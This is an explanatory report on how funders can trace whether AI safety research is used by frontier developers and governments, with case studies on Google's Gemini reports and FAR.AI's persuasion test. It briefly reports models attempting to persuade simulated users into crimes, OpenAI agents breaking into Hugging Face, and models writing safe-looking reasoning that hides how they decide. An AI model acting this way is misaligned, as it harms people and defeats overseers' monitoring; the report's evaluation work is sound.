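# Tracing the uptake of funded AI safety research by frontier AI companies and governments

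## What uptake means and who looks for it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of it is technical, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or methods for keeping a model under human control. Some of it concerns policy, such as proposals for what governments should ask of companies before they release a model. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do a good deal of this research in-house. Foundations, private donors and governments pay for much of the rest through grants to universities, nonprofits and individuals.

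Grantees rarely control the AI systems they study. Developers decide how to train a model, which tests to run on it and when to release it, and governments set the laws developers must follow. A grant therefore does most of its good, if it does any, through the choices of developers and governments, so the funder has reason to ask whether they used the work it paid for. Uptake is the use of a research result, method, tool or idea by an AI company or a government. A trace is evidence of uptake, such as a citation, a line of code, a public statement or the hiring of a grantee.

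Funders of other research asked the same question long before AI safety was a field. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) linked the demand for measurable results to a perception that taxpayers were getting too little from university research. Much of the vocabulary for studying uptake comes from that older literature, which is mostly about social science and public policy.

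### From a grant to lower risk

A funder of safety research is counting on several steps happening in sequence. The grant pays for an output, such as a paper, a dataset, a piece of software or a trained person. Someone at a company or in a government notices the output and uses it. That use changes a decision, so that a developer adds a safeguard, for example, or a regulator asks for a test. The changed decision then makes serious harm from AI less likely. Any of these steps can fail, and the later ones are harder for the funder to observe.

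| Link | What a funder can observe |
|---|---|
| Grant to output | Nearly everything. The grantee reports to the funder, and most outputs are public. |
| Output to notice | Some of it: mentions in company or government documents, invitations, emails that the grantee passes on. Silent reading leaves no trace. |
| Notice to use | Some of it: public code, test results in a developer's publications, statements by staff. Internal use stays hidden unless the user discloses it. |
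| Use to changed decision | Little. Companies seldom publish their reasons, so the funder needs an account from someone who was there. |
| Changed decision to lower risk | Almost nothing directly. The funder has to argue for this link. |

Much of what an outsider can see in the middle of the chain comes from two kinds of document, system cards and safety frameworks. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Frameworks commonly have an if-then form. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help to someone trying to make biological weapons, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen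 name three AI companies, a UK government department and two nonprofits among those that developed this structure, so the idea itself came from several sources.

A system card describes one model at one moment, while a framework sets terms for later models. Developers write both, choose what to leave out, and cover different risks. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google was the only major developer whose framework tracked manipulation of users as a formal capability. A grantee working on manipulation would therefore have had only one major developer's framework to check for signs of uptake.

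### Four levels of uptake

"They used our research" can mean almost anything, so it helps to grade how far the use went. Suppose that a small university group wins a grant to build a test of how often a model conceals mistakes in the computer code it writes. (The group and everything that happens to it here are invented.)

- Noticed: an engineer at a frontier developer reads the group's paper and recommends it to colleagues. Nobody runs the test.
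- Tried: a team at the developer runs the test once, on one model, writes down the score and moves on.
- Used routinely: the developer adds the test to the set that it runs on every new model before release.
- Changed a decision: a new model does badly on the test, and the developer holds back the release for three weeks to retrain it.

The first level barely counts as use, but it belongs on the scale because the others depend on it. The order of the levels above it is loose, because a single trial can stop a release, while a test can run routinely for years without anyone acting on a score. "Used routinely" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds unless someone can say what happens when a model fails the test.

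Landry and colleagues used a finer scale of six stages. Researchers first send their results to practitioners (transmission). Practitioners then read and understand them (cognition), cite them in their own reports and strategies (reference), try to adopt them (effort), let them influence a choice (influence) and finally apply or extend them (application). The team surveyed 1,129 Canadian social scientists by mail in 1998 and found that the main barrier was at the first stage, in sending practitioners any results at all.

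That finding may not carry over to AI safety, where the community is small and many grantees know people at the companies. The survey also relied on researchers to report what other people had done with their work, and a researcher is poorly placed to know whether an official "read and understood" a report. Funders who send questionnaires to their grantees will have the same problem.

### Three kinds of use

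A level records how far use went, but not what the research did for the people who used it. Carol Weiss, who spent years working on how the US government used social research, addressed that problem in a 1979 paper. She distinguished seven meanings of "use", which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. They range from the direct application of a discovery to the gradual spread of ideas into the way officials think. Evaluators today mostly work with three kinds of use. According to *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, this shorter scheme builds on Weiss's typology and on the work of later scholars, notably Pelz.

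In instrumental use, the research directly settles, or helps to settle, a specific decision. The invented developer that delays a release because of a test score is using the test instrumentally. Conceptual use changes how people see a problem without dictating what they do about it. An official who reads several papers on deceptive behaviour in AI models, and from then on asks every company about it, has used them conceptually, even though no single paper led to a particular act. In symbolic use, the research lends respectability to a decision it did not influence. For example, a company that has already decided to release a model may cite a reassuring study in the announcement.

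The three kinds of use differ in how easily they can be detected. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing the impact of research on policy, treats instrumental use as potentially measurable, because the users know they are doing it and there may be evidence of it. Conceptual use is indirect but still potentially measurable. Symbolic use is the hardest to detect, because the people involved may not admit to it or even be aware of it, so the evaluator ends up judging their motives. This is a problem for anyone who tracks uptake through citations, because a citation in a government paper looks the same whether the study determined the decision or was cited only for appearance.

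Instrumental use is the easiest kind of uptake to document, but it is probably not the most common. Weiss wrote in 1977, in a passage quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends*, that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* found the same pattern in public health agencies. Participants who used research used it mainly for conceptual purposes, and they more often turned to other information when deciding on a specific action. If so, a funder who counts only instrumental use will miss most of what its grants do, at least in policy.

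Another reason for Weiss's pessimism about instrumental use is that, according to AcaWiki's summary, a commissioned study can settle a decision only if many conditions hold at once. The decision must be well defined, identifiable people must be responsible for it, and it must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive while those people are still deliberating, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss also thought that social science seldom produces technology that others can replicate. This applies to AI governance papers about as well as it did to sociology, but much less to technical safety research, a good part of which consists of test sets and software that a developer can download and run right away. Instrumental use should therefore be more common and easier to trace for technical research.

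### The funders

The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it gave $46 million to technical AI safety in 2024 and $157 million, through more than 200 grants, in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the 2025 total at $351 million because it also counts security work and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). On that wider definition, Coefficient Giving expects the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds and reports $409 million for 2025. None of these totals is wrong, but they count different things, so anyone comparing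 uptake with spending has to choose which one to use.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project drew more than 800 applications and chose 60 of them, with £27 million in total funding, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. "Actionability" was one of the shortlisting criteria, which suggests that the institute had use in mind from the start. Because the institute can also use the research itself, it can see the steps between funding and use much better than a private foundation can. A second round was due in summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely that year.

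Three smaller funders appear in later cases. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry body Frontier Model Forum manages, began in October 2023 with just over $10 million and pays for independent research, including outside testing of frontier models. Manifund judges in its bulletin that the fund is winding down. Manifund is an online platform for public grant proposals. It also gives budgets to "regrantors", people who know the field and choose grants on their own authority, and its *Regranting in 2026* reports that 13 of them gave away $2 million in 2025. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, directed a little over $1 million to five frontier AI projects in the first half of 2026. Three of those grants pay for tests or data standards that Founders Pledge wants used by government bodies, including the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose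 AI models.

Some frontier developers also fund safety research. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies as contributors to the fund. The developer Thinking Machines Lab offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

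This overlap changes what uptake means. When a developer has helped to pay for a project, its staff have probably heard of the result already, so "noticed" is weak evidence of uptake. The developer may also have wanted the work enough to do it in-house if nobody else had, in which case the other funders' money may have added less. But one of the models that Landry and colleagues review predicts that research is used more when researchers and users have sustained and intense contact, and funding a project gives a developer an opportunity to explain what it needs.

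Money from elsewhere is also partly tied to the industry. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. If even a small part of the money reaches safety research, there will be many more grants whose uptake someone might want to trace.

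### Why papers and citations do not settle the matter

Most funders already have a list of the papers their grantees published, and anyone can look up how often other academics cited them. Both measures belong to the early part of the chain. A paper is an output, and an academic citation shows that another researcher noticed it, but that researcher may have no connection to any company or government. The ladder that Landry and colleagues used does not include academic citations. Its third stage, reference, means a citation in practitioners' reports and strategies, and three more stages lie above it.

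Citation counts also miss use that doesn't involve a paper. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee. An academic citation index would have no entry for this use of a grantee's expertise. Citation counts can miss software use too, because an engineer who installs a grantee's library has no reason to cite anything. A funder that ranked its grants by citations could easily place a much-cited paper that no developer ever acted on above a tool that several developers run every week.

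### Why uptake does not show that risk fell

Coefficient describes its purpose as reducing worst-case risks from AI, and the other funders have similar aims. Uptake is a step towards that, but research can be taken up without reducing risk. Much of the funded research consists of tests, which help identify a risk but don't reduce it by themselves. Berger and Oehlsen make this distinction when they separate "visibility" into what models can do from "safeguards" against it.

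The research may also be mistaken, or right only under narrow conditions. Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers from groups that Coefficient had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from the research organisation RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Both may be right, because they looked at somewhat different conditions. But a government would tend to tighten its rules if it took up the first finding and relax them if it took up the second, and a tally of uptake would count the two as equal successes.

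How well research is used also matters. Founders Pledge points out that the same model can get different scores on the same test when nobody records the testing conditions, and warns that legal requirements to test can create an appearance of safety without the substance. A safeguard can even increase risk if it gives a developer the confidence to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

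Real-world outcomes are little help in sorting out these cases. An evaluator of a malaria programme can count deaths before and after it, but the harms that most worry AI safety funders are catastrophes that have not happened. Another year without one is very weak evidence about whether a particular grant made one less likely. The last link of the chain therefore depends on a technical argument about the method: what it detects or prevents, how often it fails, and what the developer does then.

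## Stating a claim of uptake and choosing tests for it

Tracing uptake starts with stating the claim so that it could turn out to be false. A grantee's report that "labs use our work" is too vague for a funder to check. It is true if one engineer at one company downloaded a dataset, and nobody could show it to be false, because some unnamed company might be using the work.

### A claim that can fail

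A testable claim states who used what, from which date, at which level of uptake, and in place of what. The invented university group that built a test of how often a model conceals mistakes in its code might claim this:

> Since March 2026, Developer A's pre-release testing team has run the group's concealment test on every new model instead of reading a sample of the model's code by hand.

Each part of the claim can be wrong separately. If the only user was a researcher in another team who ran the test once, the group has named the wrong user and overstated the level of uptake, and can claim only "tried". If the developer read the paper and then wrote its own test, it took up the idea but not the software. That is still uptake, but the evidence for it will be in documents and people's memories, not in the developer's code.

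"In place of what" is the easiest part to leave out. If Developer A already had an equivalent test, the group's version may have changed very little, however often the developer runs it. (Estimating how little is a separate job.)

Separating claims about use from claims about causes also helps. Showing that Developer A runs a test takes only evidence that it does so, while showing that Developer A delayed a release because of the test takes evidence about its reasons. Before looking for that evidence, the evaluator should list rival explanations, such as the developer's own staff having the same worry or a large customer having complained. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but a 2019 addendum to the article accepts that they need not be. A complaint and a test score can both have contributed to the same delay, so finding one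 cause doesn't rule out the other.

### Tracing forward and tracing backward

An evaluator can trace forward from a grant, following its outputs to whoever used them, or trace backward from a change, such as a new kind of test in a developer's system card, to work out what led to it. Of the 144 studies of health research and policy in *Looking both ways*, 68 assessed the impact of particular research, nearly all by tracing forward. Another 67 assessed how policymakers had used research, nearly all by tracing backward. Only nine drew on both approaches.

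Funders tend to trace forward because they want to account for their own money. If they trace every grant, they also find the ones whose outputs nobody used. But they will miss uptake that the grantee hasn't heard about, and uptake through an intermediary, as when an engineer picks up an idea from a review article without seeing the original paper. Forward tracing can also make research look more important than it was. In 26 of the 68 impact assessments, the evaluators questioned only researchers, who are unlikely to know what other factors favored the same decision.

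Tracing backward from a decision means considering the research alongside everything else that shaped the decision, which gives a more realistic idea of how much the research mattered. It can also reveal influence that the funder never expected. However, because backward tracing starts from a change, it cannot show how often grants fail to produce one. It also misses cases where research prevented a change. If a developer drops a plan to weaken a safeguard after reading a grantee's paper, an outsider sees no change.

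Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2021), in *Looking for evidence of research impact and use*, traced impact both forward from research and backward from policy, using childhood obesity policy in the Australian state of New South Wales. They started with 148 local research projects and found that 16% had affected local policy. For a further 19%, decision-makers knew of the research but the team found no evidence that it had influenced them. A funder that loosely claimed "policymakers engaged with our research" could have added the two figures and more than doubled its success rate. The team then worked backward from three policy initiatives and found direct uses of specific studies, but also indirect uses of research that had become part of a broader body of knowledge. Counting projects is a poor way to detect these indirect uses.

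For AI safety, forward tracing is usually the easier place to start, because the funder already has a list of outputs and can contact the grantee. Backward tracing needs a change that outsiders can see and, ideally, someone at the company who will explain it. It is probably worth the effort for a few grants where the claimed effect is large.

### Four tests

Whichever end the evaluator starts from, they usually have only a few clues about a single case, with no control group. Political scientists handle this situation with process tracing, which means examining clues about the sequence of events within one case to judge which explanation fits best. Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests for such clues in 1997, according to the *Process tracing briefing* by TASO, a British charity that studies access to higher education. Collier, adapting a version by Andrew Bennett, sorts the tests by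 whether a claim must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish the claim.

Suppose that the claim is "Developer A took its concealment test from the group".

A straw in the wind is a clue that is neither necessary for the claim to be true nor enough to establish it. For example, two of the developer's engineers attended the group's workshop a month before the developer began testing. This fits the claim, but engineers attend many workshops. Several such clues pointing the same way can still give the claim some support.

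A claim must pass a hoop test, but passing doesn't prove the claim. The developer can only have taken the safety test from the group if it started using the test after the group had shown it to someone. If the developer's records show that it ran the same test a year earlier, the claim fails. The relevant date is when a draft or talk first reached the company, which may be months before publication, so an evaluator who uses the publication date could reject a true claim.

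Smoking-gun evidence establishes a claim of uptake if it is found, but its absence weakens the claim only slightly. Suppose a developer's public code contains a research group's test questions and a misspelt variable name from the group's own files. That would be hard to explain unless the developer had copied from the group. If no such code is public, the developer may still have used the questions, because it can keep its testing code private.

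A doubly decisive test settles the matter either way. If Developer A kept a complete register of its tests and where each one came from, and let the evaluator read it, a single entry would confirm the claim or rule it out. Outsiders can rarely expect that kind of access, and Collier notes that single tests of this strength are rare in social science. Researchers usually combine weaker tests instead. Collier's teaching example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which hoop tests clear two suspects in the death of a racehorse trainer, and the case against the real culprit, the horse, rests mostly on straws in the wind. Combining tests this way works when the list of suspects is complete, but it is riskier with an AI company because an outsider cannot list all the ideas that were circulating inside it.

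The strength of a clue depends on the claim. The misspelt variable name is a smoking gun for copying, but only a straw in the wind for "Developer A began to worry about concealed mistakes because of the group", since the developer may already have been worried and used the most convenient tool. The strength of a clue also depends on background knowledge. A term that the group coined is close to a smoking gun when it appears in a system card, as long as nobody else uses it, but it is a weak clue once it has become common in the field.

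The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* uses the plainer labels "need to find" for evidence whose absence counts against a claim and "love to find" for evidence whose presence counts strongly for it. The Bank's evaluators treat these as matters of degree, and their main example shows what an evaluator can do when the user of the research won't talk.

The evaluators wanted to know whether the Bank's ideas had reached a country's government through a domestic think tank. They could not interview the national officials, and the think tank answered their questions with a brief written statement. So they compared the think tank's earlier publications, successive drafts of the Bank's own report and the think tank's later report for the government, and noted when each idea first appeared. Many of the ideas were absent from the think tank's early work but appeared in the early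 Bank drafts and then in the think tank's report. The evaluators rightly call this evidence indirect, since both organisations could have taken an idea from someone else. They were also part of the Bank and so were judging their own organisation's influence, much as a funder does when it traces its own grants. Still, the method requires only dated documents from the organisation that may have used the research, and AI developers publish these as system cards and safety frameworks.

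When a search finds no evidence of uptake, the evaluator has to ask how likely it was to find some if uptake had occurred. TASO repeats an example from Bennett and Checkel in which a person who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that the pocket is empty. An evaluator who finds no mention of a grantee in a system card has much weaker evidence that the grantee's work wasn't used, because a system card is only one of many places where evidence of uptake could appear.

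### The same reasoning in numbers

Bayesian reasoning makes "strong" and "slight" more exact. The evaluator starts with a prior, the probability they give the claim before seeing the new evidence. They then estimate how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose that a developer has changed how it tests its models, and the evaluator puts the probability that the change drew on a grantee's paper at 0.3. If it did, the developer's documents would cite the paper with probability 0.6. If it did not, they would still cite it with probability 0.1, perhaps as general background. Now imagine 100 such changes. Thirty drew on the paper, and 18 of those come with a citation. Seventy did not, and 7 of those come with a citation anyway. That makes 25 citations, of which 18 are signs of real use:

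(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

Of the 75 changes without a citation, 12 still drew on the paper, so finding no citation lowers the probability that a change drew on it to 12/75, or 0.16.

The result for a missing citation depends heavily on the assumption that developers usually cite what they use. If they rarely cite anyone, a missing citation is weaker evidence against uptake.

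| Citing habits | Chance of a citation if the change drew on the paper | Chance if it did not | Probability after finding one | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers often cite what they use | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Developers rarely cite anyone | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Developers rarely cite, and often only for background | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

In the middle row, a citation is as informative as before, because it is still six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. But the absence of a citation now barely lowers the probability from 0.3. In the bottom row, the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true even with a citation. The four tests are extreme cases of the same arithmetic. In a hoop test, the evidence is almost certain to exist if the claim is true, and in a smoking-gun test, it is almost certain not to exist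 if the claim is false.

All these probabilities are invented. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence on how citation relates to use, based on 86 policy documents on childhood obesity from New South Wales. Only 47% of the documents cited any research on obesity. Some described a process for considering research but didn't cite the research considered, and others quoted findings without naming a source. The researchers often could not tell whether a cited study had influenced anything. Both kinds of error were therefore common in that field. System cards may be better or worse, but an evaluator should not assume that a missing citation means the research wasn't used.

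The prior matters as well. With the first row's citing habits, a citation raises a prior of 0.1 to only 0.4, but a prior of 0.5 to 0.86. Two people who disagree about a case can use this calculation to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or the prior.

Further evidence can raise the probability quickly if it is independent. For example, a former employee who has not seen the citation might tell the evaluator that the team worked from the paper. If such a statement is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises from 0.72 to about 0.93. If the second piece of evidence is instead the next model's system card, which repeats the same paragraph and citation, the probability barely changes.

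Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, built this reasoning into a method called Contribution Tracing and applied it to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. One of its aims is to reduce confirmation bias, and I would guess that most of the benefit comes from

 writing the probabilities down before looking. An evaluator who has committed to 0.6 and 0.1 cannot decide afterwards that a missing citation never mattered. For the final report, the World Bank advises against numbers in most cases and offers a scale of phrases instead. On that scale 0.72 is roughly "probably" and 0.16 is close to "very probably not".

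### What to arrange when making the grant

Much of this is easier if the funder prepares before the research begins. It can ask the applicant to name a particular team or office as the intended user, rather than "industry", and then ask that user what result, if any, would change what they do. It can also record a baseline of what the user does now, which may need only a short interview and saved copies of the current system card and safety framework. This baseline later fills in the "in place of what" part of the claim. The funder can then set a date to check again. Naming a user has risks, because a friendly team may run a test once as a favour, and a funder that checks only the named user will miss uptake by others.

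The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for part of this in its Alignment Project. Under the "actionable" criterion in AISI's *How to apply*, a proposal should have tangible outputs, set out how the findings will reach the people who might apply them, and consider what industry or regulators need. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and worked with those applicants on their theories of change (their accounts of how the research would lead to the intended result). The timetable gave each applicant four weeks with a "research sponsor" to do this and finish the full application. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final proposals, which is sensible because someone who has helped write a theory of change is likely to believe it.

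The first-stage application form for AISI's Alignment Project was less demanding. It allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. It had no field for a named user, a baseline or a later date for checking uptake, though a good sponsor may have raised all of these at the next stage.

One funded project shows what such fields might contain. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, which they hope will make the results of training easier to predict. An invented example of a testable claim is that by the end of 2028 a named team at a developer will have trained a model with this optimiser instead of the one it used in 2026. The baseline is which optimiser the team used in 2026, a single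 fact that the developer might share only in confidence.

Another project, by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, is harder to test for uptake. It studies the rules and incentives around deployed AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. The likeliest uptake is conceptual, because the research produces nothing to install. The baseline would have to record how the intended readers describe the problem today, for instance whether a regulator's guidance treats an AI system's memory as something to control.

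The follow-up check for uptake should take place well after the grant ends. Alignment Project grants last 6 to 24 months, and AISI asks for a final evaluation report, including "overall impact", on completion. Most of the forward-tracing studies in *Looking both ways* collected data between 2 and 20 years after the findings were available. AI companies move faster than health ministries, but a test that a grantee finishes in the last month of a grant will not be in routine use anywhere when the final report is due.

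Asking applicants to write more about impact is unlikely to help much. From 2009, the UK's research councils required applicants to attach a two-page "Pathways to Impact" statement explaining how they would engage with users outside academia, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. Researchers often left it to the end and suspected that it had no real effect on funding decisions, according to the University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean*. The councils' parent body dropped the requirement in March 2020 as part of a drive to cut bureaucracy, which Research Professional News had reported earlier in *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement*.

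A dated prediction is shorter and can turn out to be wrong. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Coefficient Giving's staff were already writing these when it was called Open Philanthropy. The form, which appears in the slides for Prieto's talk *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), has columns for the confidence, the prediction, the date and a later score of true, false or not assessed. A grant investigator could enter "30%: a frontier developer runs this test on every new model" with a date two years away, and an evaluator would later have a prior that nobody could have adjusted to fit the outcome. Open Philanthropy acknowledged as a weakness that the person who made a prediction typically scored it too. Someone else should score predictions about uptake, because a phrase like "runs this test" can be interpreted generously.

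## Finding methods, tools and outside testers in use at AI companies

Technical grantees often report that a developer uses their work. The evidence ranges from the developer's own statement about how it trains its models to the grantee's word alone.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | Highest level of uptake it can prove | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer states that it uses the method to train or deploy a released model | Used routinely, or changed a decision if the statement names the decision | Whether the method came from the grantee |
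| A developer's technical report describes how it ran the method | Tried, on the models in the report | Whether anyone acted on the result |
| The grantee and company staff publish a paper together | Tried, in research | Whether the teams that build and release models ever saw it |
| The company's public code depends on the grantee's software | Tried, or used routinely in research if the dependency lasts | What the company's private code contains |
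| The grantee says so | Noticed, at most | Everything the grantee could not see |

A developer's statement ranks first as evidence because the developer knows its own practices, and because employees or reporters could contradict a specific published claim if it were false. The ranking is only rough, since companies like to appear attentive to outside research. A vague sentence of thanks in a launch post is weaker evidence than a dated email in which an engineer asks the grantee to fix a bug.

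Code is the easiest evidence to check. A software project normally has a file listing the outside packages it needs, so anyone can search a company's public repositories for the grantee's package. Download counts are much less useful because they don't show who downloaded the package or why.

The grantee's account comes last because grantees see only their own side of the exchange. For example, the staff page *Kellin Pelrine* at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, credits the findings of Pelrine's teams with strengthening safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The claim may well be true, but an evaluator can't check it because it names no safeguard, version or date. A funder that repeats a grantee's account adds no evidence to it, even if the claim looks more independent on the funder's website.

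Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that Google used tools from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, in a decision about a released model. To test whether Gemini 3 Pro could automate AI research, Google ran METR's benchmark RE-Bench with a minimally changed version of METR's scaffold, which is software that lets a model run commands and work through a task in steps. Google judged from the scores that the model was well below the threshold in its safety framework. The report does not show that METR's tools changed the decision, since Google might have reached the same conclusion with a test of its own.

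The report also mentions a Panoplia Laboratories trial that tested whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. Google considered the preliminary results when it judged the biological risk from Gemini 3 Pro, although the trial had used an older Gemini model. The Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated the trial, so Google was using research partly funded by its own industry body.

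### A training practice in production

Developers say less about training than about testing, because training methods are commercial secrets, but Google's report gives one useful detail about how it trained Gemini 3 Pro. Models like this write out intermediate "thoughts" before they answer, and people can read these for signs of misbehaviour. If a developer rewards a model for thoughts that look safe, the model may learn to write such thoughts even when they don't reflect how it reaches its answers. Google reports that it penalised Gemini 3 Pro for long thoughts during training but, with minor exceptions, computed the other rewards without looking at the thoughts. Google says its concern for keeping thoughts readable is "in line with" a July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

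This is the strongest kind of evidence that the practice is in production, but much weaker evidence that the paper led Google to adopt it. "In line with" would also be accurate if Google had trained its models this way for years. Google DeepMind staff also helped write the paper, as did people from the UK AI Security Institute and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A funder of one of the co-authors from outside Google could fairly claim that Google cites the paper and trains in a way that fits it. To claim more, the funder would need to know how Google rewarded thoughts when it trained Gemini 2.5, before the paper came out.

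### FAR.AI's persuasion test and Google

FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), measures whether a model will try to talk someone into something harmful. The model under test is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out disbelieving the statement, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The 600 topics range from harmless opinions to mass murder. The test counts attempts, not successes, partly because trying to persuade real people of the worst items would be unethical.

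The test exposed a gap in existing safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with extreme crimes, but tried to persuade the simulated user to commit them in 59 of 100 cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when prompted, tried to persuade a user to join ISIS.

Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 in the first half of 2026 for evaluations meant for the EU AI Office. In explaining the grant, it wrote that after FAR.AI disclosed its findings, Google built its own manipulation evaluations and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by over 50 percentage points. The grant came after these events, so Founders Pledge can cite them as part of FAR.AI's track record but not as a result of its own funding. Some parts of its account of Google's response are better supported than others.

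| Link | Who supports it | How well |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI told Google about its results | FAR.AI | Probably true, and an email would prove it |
| Google began working on a fix | FAR.AI | Secondhand |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 50 points fewer attempts in two categories | FAR.AI's measurements | Well, though Google has withdrawn older versions |
| The disclosure caused the fall | FAR.AI, "in part" | Mainly by timing |
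| The improvement lasted | Nobody | FAR.AI's later results contradict it |
| FAR.AI's work led Google to build its manipulation tests | Founders Pledge, by implication | By timing only |

FAR.AI did measure a fall, but it was narrower than the funder's sentence suggests. FAR.AI compared three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro: previews from 25 March and 6 May 2025, and the stable version from 17 June, which it tested in August. Kowal and colleagues report drops of about 50 points in two of the five extreme categories, physical violence and sexual assault of minors, and say that these show "in part the impact of this research". Kowal, Timm and colleagues' *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), a blog post on the same work, describes the result as a fall of more than 50 points on "extreme topics", and adds that Google "quickly started work" on the problem for future models.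 Founders Pledge repeats the claim without the qualifier "in part".

The dates leave little time for the disclosure to have caused the fall. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5* that the stable version, released on 17 June, was unchanged from a preview dated 5 June. FAR.AI says that it went to Google after seeing its results, and the worst of these came from the version of 6 May. If those results prompted the change, Google had at most 30 days to receive them, retrain the model and release it, which is possible but tight. Google could also have added filters around the model later in the summer, before FAR.AI's August test. Neither of FAR.AI's accounts gives the date of the disclosure. That date would provide a hoop test, because it could rule out this part of the claim, and a funder could get it by emailing its grantee.

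Another possible explanation is that Gemini's scores were already fluctuating between releases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues' *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) plots successive Gemini Pro releases and finds large swings with no overall trend towards refusal. The May version had a very high rate of persuasion attempts. If FAR.AI reported an unusually bad version, the next one would probably have scored better whatever Google did.

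The same follow-up shows that the improvement did not last. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request on the extreme topics, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 75% with a less insistent prompt and about 25% when it used more reasoning. FAR.AI published these results in February 2026. Months later, Founders Pledge described the earlier drop in compliance without mentioning the reversal.

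The reversal suggests that Google never made FAR.AI's test a routine check before release. If it had, Google would have either seen Gemini 3 Pro fail and released it anyway, or run the test in a way that gave very different results. Both seem less likely. At best, then, the disclosure changed one version of one model.

Google built manipulation tests, as Founders Pledge says, but Google describes a different origin for them. Google DeepMind reports a study in which 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards. Researchers then measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) expanded this to 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Both documents trace the approach to a 2024 Google paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, published more than a year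 before APE.

Akbulut and colleagues also review other tests of manipulation, but their reference list contains no FAR.AI paper. This is stronger evidence than usual that they did not build on FAR.AI's APE, because their review includes the test most similar to it. That test, PersuSafety, checks whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks, and FAR.AI's paper describes it as concurrent work. A team that had built on APE would probably have cited both.

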